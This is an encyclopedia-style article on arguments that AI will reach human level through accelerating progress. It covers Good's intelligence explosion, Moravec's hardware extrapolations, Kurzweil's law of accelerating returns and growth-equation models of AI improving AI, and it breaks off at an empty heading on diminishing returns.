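# Human-level machine intelligence by accelerating steps: the case for rapid progress and the dispute over sudden turns

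## What it means to reach human level by accelerating steps

Human-level machine intelligence is the stage of artificial intelligence (AI) development at which machines can do people's intellectual work about as well as people can. Since the 1960s, a number of writers have argued that machines will reach this level through faster and faster advances, because each improved machine makes the next one easier to build. Those who accept this general picture still disagree about how sudden the progress will be. Some expect rapid but smooth progress that people can see coming, while others expect sharp turns, where many years' worth of progress arrives at once and leaves little time to react.

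In outline, the argument for an early arrival runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a physical process, and machines can match what it does.
2. The ability of machines grows at least exponentially.
3. Each advance helps to produce the next.
4. Therefore machines will reach human level soon, and sooner than a straight-line projection suggests.

### Origins of the argument

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an early defence of the claim that machines can match people. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He also pointed out that digital computers are universal, which means that one with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Playing the game well would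 therefore require a suitable program and more capacity, but no new kind of hardware. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questions.

The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, added the idea that progress would speed itself up. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to the baby Newton would add only slightly to the cost. People could educate the resulting machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed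 that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.

Good (1966), the version that later writers quote, is usually dated 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

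In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined this reasoning with a measured trend. The roboticist Hans Moravec had documented decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, and on that basis Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Once it arrived, he argued, it would create its own successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's date passed without any such machine, but Vinge's range runs to 2030.

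Good and Vinge both start the loop with a machine that already equals or exceeds people. An argument about how soon machines *reach* human level needs the loop to start earlier, with systems that are weaker than their designers but can still help them. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that a system far below human level could in principle start the process, but he did not think it obvious that such systems would exist. AI researchers have since made increasing use of AI systems in their own work, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. It argues that once AI can do all of that work, better software alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances, even if the amount of hardware stayed the same.

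### Where the premises are open to doubt

Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can match human intelligence. The first has three premises: the brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws, people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a system that behaves as intelligently as a person counts as human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

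Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could ever reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that even if they are right, the brain could be some other kind of machine, which engineers could then copy. John Searle's objection, that a simulated mind might lack real understanding, does not affect an argument about what machines can do. Chalmers takes the possibility that something non-physical helps produce human behaviour more seriously. He finds little evidence for it but considers the matter unsettled. The evolutionary argument is also open to doubt, because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

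Neither argument gives a date, so the case for any particular date has to come from the premises about growth and feedback. Writers have also meant very different things by "soon". Chalmers defined it as "within centuries" and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040. In 2025, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* said there was a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade.

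The premise about growth depends on what one measures. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, measures "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each year, better hardware multiplies the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and more efficient algorithms contribute a further factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold increase every year, while warning that each factor is uncertain.

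Effective compute, however, is an input to AI. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that only the inputs were growing exponentially, and said he could find no evidence of the same growth in what the systems could do. When he asked Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known believer in exponential progress, about this, Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly was describing the systems of 2017, and far more measurements of ability are now available to compare with his observation. But exponential growth in inputs still doesn't imply exponential growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that a steady exponential rise in effective compute may produce linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between.

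An argument of this kind can also depend on the choice of scale. Chalmers observes that it can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of the same measure, for instance its logarithm. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so saying that ability grows exponentially means little without naming a quantity that matters in its own right, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish.

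Even if each advance helps to produce the next, the total gain may be small. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation instead yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the feedback never stops, but all the generations together add only about 21 per cent. In mathematical models of AI improving AI, the outcome depends largely on this rate of return. Kelly adds a practical limit, which is that experiments on living cells or subatomic particles take calendar time that more thinking does not shorten.

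### Four shapes of growth

"Accelerating" has two meanings in this literature, and writers often switch between them. In the loose sense, a quantity accelerates if it gains more each year than the year before. Steady exponential growth does this, even though its percentage growth rate stays constant. In the strict sense, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The tenfold yearly growth in effective compute is acceleration only in the loose sense.

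The table below shows an invented score for machine ability over time. All four columns start at 100 and gain 11 per cent in the first year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 123 | 125 | 123 | 123 |
| 3 | 137 | 143 | 136 | 137 |
| 5 | 169 | 200 | 158 | 169 |
| 6 | 188 | 250 | 166 | 540 |
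| 8 | 232 | 500 | 174 | 666 |
| 9 | 258 | 1,000 | 176 | 740 |
| 10 | 287 | no finite value | 177 | 823 |

The exponential column grows at a steady 11 per cent a year and doubles about every six and a half years. In the hyperbolic column the growth rate rises with the score, so the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the one after that fifteen months. Its formula, 1,000 divided by the years left until year 10, reaches infinity in year 10. An infinite score is physically impossible, so the formula must stop applying by then. Chalmers quotes an example of the same pattern, published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years.

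According to Genewein and colleagues, friction in finite systems usually slows the growth well before that point and produces an S-curve. Vinge also described such a future, in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work needed to improve it further.

Suppose human level is a score of 500. A straight line drawn from the first year's gain reaches it after about 36 years. The exponential curve takes a little over 15 years, the hyperbolic curve takes 8, and the sharp turn gets there by year 6. The S-curve never reaches it. Exponential growth therefore beats the straight line even though its growth rate stays constant. But in year 2 the four scores are within two points of each other, and any realistic measurement error would hide the difference. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about real forecasts. They argue that some forces speed progress up while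 others slow it down, and that early on it is very hard to measure which are growing faster.

One way to measure a sharp turn is to count how many years of progress on the earlier trend arrive at once. In the last column the score reaches 540 in year 6. On the earlier trend of 11 per cent a year it would have reached that score in year 16, so the turn is a jump of ten years. The size of the jump depends on the assumed trend. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first five years would not have expected 540 until about year 32, and would call the same event a jump of 26 years.

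A sharp turn also gives less warning than hyperbolic growth. Someone following the hyperbolic column can see each doubling come sooner than the last. The sharp-turn column is identical to the exponential one up to year 5, so the scores until then give no sign of the turn. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, similarly distinguishes AI gradually passing people in "one capability after another" from an explosion that starts at a discrete point and may be impossible to reverse.

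### Where human level lies

No real score marks human level, as 500 did in the example, and writers define the level quite differently. For Turing, a machine reaches it by passing for a person in conversation. Chalmers defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, and uses AI+ for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 in *Intelligence Explosion*, started from a more demanding definition. Their working definition, as quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*, was systems that match or exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.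 A system could meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for years without meeting the one in the draft.

These standards matter more because machine ability rises unevenly. AI systems are well above people at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are. Turing noted that a man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic was slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise lose the imitation game because it thought in a way quite unlike a person. The human standard also changes, since people with better tools and education can do more. The Google DeepMind report fixes its reference point at roughly the performance of today's individuals.

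Kelly makes a more basic objection, that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass humans. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a dolphin. There is no scientific basis for such a ranking, because each animal combines many kinds of thinking in different strengths. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He also expects engineering trade-offs to prevent any one system from excelling at everything, much as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task.

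The usual way to avoid ranking intelligence on a single scale is to list the tasks that people do, measure each one separately, and note when a machine does it as well as a person. Machines could then reach human level by matching people on every task, even if no single machine did them all. A collection of specialised systems would have much the same effect on the people who now do the work.

Chalmers had rebuilt the rest of the argument along these lines seven years before Kelly wrote. His version needs only some capacity that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that capacity, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. Programming is the obvious candidate for the first capacity. Whether the link holds is an open question for each ability, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

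The list is an answer to Kelly on whether machines can reach human level, but it leaves much of the question of when open, because the date depends on which tasks are on the list and whether doing "most" of them is enough. Fast progress on the easy tasks is also weak evidence of how soon machines will do the last few, which may be the ones that delay everything else.

### One step or many

Genewein and colleagues also argue that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be a more accurate picture than a single transformative step at the arrival of AGI. They say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. They treat intelligence as a continuum and think machines are unlikely to stop near the human point on it. Much further along they place superintelligence, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands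 of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They describe four routes from human level to superintelligence, which may run in parallel: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

Some of the changes in the series would require no gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people and organisations could then afford work that only a few organisations can afford now.

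This is an extrapolation by a company that builds such systems, and it does not resolve the dispute over sharp turns. Each change in a series may be gradual or abrupt. Even if the cost of machine work falls smoothly, it can affect a particular trade suddenly when it drops below the cost of human work.

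## Extrapolating from computing power and the brain

The oldest way to predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and when a cheap computer will do as much. Hans Moravec, whose record of hardware trends Vinge had relied on, spent three decades refining this calculation at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University. It requires only the size of the gap between computers and the brain, and the time computers take to double in power. The calculation gives a date for the hardware, which is also the date for human-level intelligence only if machines' abilities keep up with their hardware. Most of the dispute is about that assumption.

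### From the retina to the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose the retina because researchers understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its volume, matching all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

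Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check gives the estimate little support.

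Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals instead, assuming 100 trillion links between groups of neurons in the cortex, each carrying about 100 signals a second. This gives 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the number of signals is a poor guide to how much useful computing they do. He granted that relying on the retina could make his estimate too high or too low, since evolution may have packed more or less computing into it than into average brain tissue.

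### Closing the millionfold gap

In *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak to do the work of a brain. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings of computing power. He wrote that the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. The table applies each of these rates from 1999 onwards, using both Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and one a hundred times higher.

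| Doubling time | Gap of 1 million | Gap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2019 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2029 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2039 | 2052 |

Moravec gave two different estimates of how long the same gap would take to close. *Rise of the Robots* gives 30 or 40 years, while *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives two or three decades. Both cite the same doubling times and assume that the then-current pace would continue, and Moravec does not explain why the estimates differ.

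The predicted date depends less on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on how quickly computing power doubles. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so it delays the date by under seven years at the fastest rate and by ten at the middle one. J. Storrs Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, attributes the difference to Moravec assuming efficient programs that achieve the same results as a piece of brain, and Kurzweil assuming a more detailed simulation of how the brain does it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in the late 1990s, allowed for anything from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. That range spans a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year, whereas changing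 the doubling time from one year to two moves Moravec's date by twenty years.

All this holds only while computing power keeps doubling. If hardware stops improving partway, a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power could determine whether cheap machines ever match it.

### Why Moravec tied ability to hardware

Moravec argued that AI improves at about the pace at which its researchers get faster computers. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so as computing prices fell, researchers bought more machines at lower prices instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to succeed at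 tasks that had defeated researchers for decades. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 per cent of the time with a 25-MIPS laptop.

Reading machines followed the same pattern. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-programmed detectors for parts of letters, and above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Chess programs kept improving through the decades in which robotics stood still, seemingly because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity.

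Hanson objected to the choice of chess, vision and speech as examples, because many AI researchers had avoided those fields, thinking processor speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers. Moravec replied that these researchers had been wrong to think they could copy intelligence by reproducing only conscious thought. The unconscious part, he said, requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He thus conceded that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and hardware trends do not show how fast that knowledge grows.

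Steady improvement in hardware doesn't rule out sharp turns in what machines can do. The price of computing fell steadily while the computing power available to an AI researcher stayed flat for thirty years and then grew 500-fold in eight.

### Robot generations and Moravec's paradox

Moravec derived from this thesis a series of robot generations that roughly repeats the evolution of the human brain, about ten million times faster. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) assigned a decade to each generation, and *Rise of the Robots* later added the computing power.

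| Comparable animal | MIPS | Decade | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure on the job |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in a simulation before doing it |
| Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reason abstractly and generalise |

The order of the steps rests on what people now call Moravec's paradox. Computers easily match adults at things like checkers and intelligence tests, but have great trouble seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old. Moravec attributes this to evolution. Animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can catch up quickly.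 Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the objects in a photograph until the 2010s.

Moravec pictured improving computer performance as water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The ladder seems to reverse this order, since reasoning comes last. Moravec reconciled the two by distinguishing narrow reasoning from reasoning about everyday life. Programs had managed the first since the 1950s, but he thought a machine would need senses and a working model of its surroundings before it could do the second.

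Events have matched Moravec's flood metaphor better than his ladder of robot generations. Gwern (2026) observes in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions produced partly with language models, that such models write, code and reason well while robots remain largely in factories. Manual skill has come late, as Moravec's paradox implies, but systems trained mostly on text gained broad ability with language and code before anyone had built the lizard-level household robot that was supposed to come first.

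The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan denies that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Researchers find neither group interesting and mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the pattern comes from how they choose tasks. Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task has fixed rules, as chess does, or is open-ended, as legal work is.

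He also warns against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, until performance on object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Nobody could have used the paradox to predict when that improvement would come, and the same is true for robotics.

### How the forecast moved and how it fared

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) looks back on thirty years of Moravec's own forecasts. The table combines that account with material from his earlier *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) and *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978).

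| When he made it | What the forecast assumed | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A programme on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| 1976 | A machine costing $1 million | In about ten years |
| 1978 | Great expense at first, then falling prices | In a decade; cheaply by 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
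| 1998 | 100 trillion instructions per second in a home computer | Before 2030 |
| 2004 | 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | About 2030 |

The early dates failed partly because they assumed that somebody would pay for a large machine, or that prices would fall much faster than usual. In 1976 Moravec expected the cost of computing to drop 100-fold in five years. From the mid-1980s he relied on the long-run trend in prices, and his date for the hardware has hardly moved since. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price he assumed for the machine tenfold, so he needed 100 times more computing per dollar. But prices fell faster in the 1990s than he had expected, which happened to offset the increase.

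The predicted hardware is now available, roughly on schedule. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 prices. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 105 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is rough, because the card is only part of a computer and reaches this speed only on work that thousands of small processors can share. Gwern calls Moravec's 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate", but gives the forecast price as $1,000, whereas it is $10,000 in Moravec's own account.

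Kurzweil's extrapolation has been less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, but the 2025 card performs about a hundredth of that.

Robots' abilities have not kept pace with the hardware. Ordinary computers passed the lizard's 5,000 MIPS long ago, but the robots Moravec predicted for 2010, able to do almost any simple chore, did not appear. There has been more progress in driving. Narayanan notes that Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he considers such cars already much safer than human drivers. Moravec said he would be refuted if robots still lacked specific human or animal skills once computers could match the whole brain. Household work may be such a skill, but it is too early to call it a refutation, since hardware at the human level has been cheap for less than two years. Hardware at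 the lizard level has been cheap for much longer, and it was evidently not enough for simple chores.

The $1,000 computer may also have been the wrong benchmark, because Moravec estimated the power needed to run a finished mind, and learning takes far more. In 1998 he himself foresaw this, describing factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results to every copy. Companies now produce language models in much the same way. The timing of a new ability therefore depends on the largest computer that somebody will pay to train it on, while the price of a home computer mainly affects how widely people can use it afterwards.

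### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) turns the trend in hardware into a general law. He describes technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage takes less time. People also invest more in computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and this second feedback raises the growth rate itself. His evidence is 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

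Such growth accelerates because its doubling times get shorter, but it is not hyperbolic. Kurzweil says that the growth rates remain finite and that the coming "Singularity" will look like a break only from the limited perspective of people today. Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbolic curve to Moravec's data on 150 machines and found only that growth was faster than exponential. In the dispute over sharp turns, Kurzweil's mathematics therefore supports a smooth curve, although he expects it to become extremely steep.

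He extends the law from computers to all technical progress, whose rate he believes doubles every decade. He therefore expected a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, within 25 years, and about 20,000 years of it in the twenty-first century. These totals are right only if each decade is counted as if it ran throughout at the rate reached by its end. With smooth doubling, they come to about 67 and 14,800 years. A more serious weakness is that overall progress, unlike computer speed, has no unit of measurement, so its rate depends on which inventions one chooses to count.

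The usual criticism is that exponential growth in technology is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of each single technology, but argues that when one approach runs out, another replaces it and the overall trend continues. Integrated circuits were the fifth such approach in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected their components to stop shrinking by 2019. Moravec adds that experts had wrongly announced the end of this shrinking before. In the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that components three micrometres wide were close to the limit, and similar warnings came in 1996.

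These failed warnings are good evidence against confident predictions that growth in computing power will stop next year. They are weaker evidence that a replacement technology will always be ready in time, because they come from one industry in one century. Moravec's candidate, components that exploit quantum interference, did not replace the silicon transistor within the decade or so he allowed.

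Growth since 2001 also counts against Kurzweil's law. Computing power has kept growing, as he said it would, but the law required doublings to become shorter and they have become longer since the late 1990s. Between a 500-MIPS laptop that Moravec priced at $1,600 in 1999 and the graphics card of 2025, computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which is between 17 and 18 doublings in roughly 25 years, or one every 17 months. The yearly factor of 1.5 that Genewein and colleagues give for computing power per dollar implies a doubling about every 20 months. Kurzweil's second feedback has held up better, since spending on AI hardware now grows faster than the hardware improves.

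### Marble and a cathedral

Even a perfect forecast of hardware would not settle whether anyone knows how to use it. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. He joked that the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs on the scale of two Newtons and three Einsteins. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued against Kurzweil in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014) that expecting computing power to produce human-level intelligence is like expecting marble to produce a cathedral, when the builders also need a design and the skill to carry it out. He thought designing such intelligence would require new theories of intelligence and of how minds develop from infancy.

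Moravec assumed that engineers would still have to find the right programs, but could do so with a feasible amount of trial and error. Evolution had found intelligence that way, in small steps that each brought some advantage, and engineers could follow the same path with biology as a guide. He expected that perfecting larger systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than the field had done so far. He also thought his colleagues underrated the importance of scale. He pointed out that nobody expects a mouse to achieve human intelligence, though its brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's. By his estimate, AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain.

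Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on examples, is the best test of this disagreement so far. According to Narayanan, its main scientific ideas existed by the 1980s, but the breakthrough in vision had to wait until researchers started using graphics processors for AI. Much of the design was therefore in place before the computing power, which is the marble in Winfield's analogy. This supports Moravec's view over McCarthy's, at least for vision.

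Other evidence favours the sceptics. Hall reasoned in 2006 that a good corporate decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars, and that a million dollars already bought enough computing for a human-level machine, on the lower estimates of the brain's computing power. "We only need to know how to program it", he wrote. Two years earlier, Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a system that performed 10 trillion operations per second for about $6 million. Nothing resembling human-level AI followed for well over a decade. Enough hardware seems necessary, as Moravec said, but the delay between having the hardware and achieving the ability has been long and irregular, so extrapolating prices gives at best the earliest date for human-level AI.

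### Whose computer sets the pace

Hanson objected that the thesis leaves unclear whether progress depends on the computing power of the typical AI researcher's machine or of the fastest machine that any researcher can use. If it depends on the typical machine, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had more than about 1 MIPS before 1990.

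Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford supercomputers. Some laboratories received the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of small processors, but in 1992 he could get only about 40 MIPS from one, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would multiply those laboratories' computing power by 100, putting them about seven years ahead. But he expected the political reaction to cost the field 90 per cent of its funding. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, this would still be a good bargain.

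Moravec then worked out the trade-off in a simple model. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, that the total budget is fixed, and that human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers | Year in which each has enough computing power |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 125 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 |

Cutting the staff by 99 per cent thus brings the hardware forward by only six years, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in the time left. He said that many advances depend on luck, which requires enough people trying. He still thought computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998, but conceded that other bottlenecks would limit progress if a few researchers suddenly received a vast amount of it.

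Hanson considered this only the start of a model because it lacked what economists call a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful discoveries for any combination of computing power and researchers. He pointed out that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. The formula matters even more once AI systems can do some of the research, because the same hardware then supplies both the computing power and part of the workforce.

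## Models of AI improving AI

The debate now centres on the kind of formula that Hanson found missing from Moravec's model. The economist Charles Jones published a standard version in 1995 to explain economic growth, and several recent models of AI improving AI adapt it. These models show the conditions under which help from AI makes AI research faster and faster, and those under which the speed-up fades.

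### The growth equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of computers. In the simplest model,

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but a is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each time S doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate about 30 per cent lower.

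While people do the research, R rises only when somebody hires more of them. But AI researchers run on computers, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that their total labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If S doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers.

If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, R rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^b, because the remaining ideas are harder. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. The table shows the resulting times when the first doubling takes six months.

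| a − b | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Eleventh doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | Just under 12 months | 4 hours | Infinite after 12 months |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 3.7 years | 3 months | Infinite after about 7.5 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.1 | 6.4 months | 7 years | 12 months | Ever slower doublings |

In the top row, S has only quadrupled after nine months. The next eight doublings would take four years at the original pace, but they happen in the remaining three months. The curve is smooth, but people would have almost as little time to react as they would to a sharp turn. A difference of 0.1 produces a less abrupt change. It is also hard to detect early, because the second doubling takes 5.6 months if the loop accelerates and 6.4 months if it fades.

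### Solomonoff's model and the road to infinity

*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), contains a predecessor of the model in the top row. As Ord summarises it, AI takes over the engineering work behind the steady doubling of computing speed. Each doubling then doubles the speed of the AI engineers, so each takes less time than the last, just as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In terms of the growth equation, Solomonoff set a to 1 and b to 0. Ord objects that each doubling of computing speed has required more labour and more capital than the one before.

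*The time scale of artificial intelligence* also gives dates for six future milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines far more capable than a single person. Solomonoff expected self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045.

Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite period even if speed does not double with each one. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast as the first, and so on, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first generation's time. These fractions add up to about 1.64. If later generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

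Whether progress can reach infinity depends on the generation time, Ord's term for the time one trip round the loop takes. The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI companies build one system after another. If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The total can still outgrow every exponential curve, but it can't reach infinity. Suppose that in the top row each generation doubles S and takes at least a month. The fourth doubling, which would take about three weeks according to the formula, then takes a month, and so does every later one. From that point growth is exponential, though very fast.

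Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but repeating that step without changing the model would soon stop helping. S itself also has ceilings, such as the best possible neural network, the limits of silicon chips and the lack of training data in many fields.

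Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would go through four phases. It would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. Whether the second phase feels like a sharp turn depends on how quickly the generation time falls. Even a rising growth rate would not show that progress was heading for infinity. A measure of ability that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on would never reach infinity.

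### Diminishing returns

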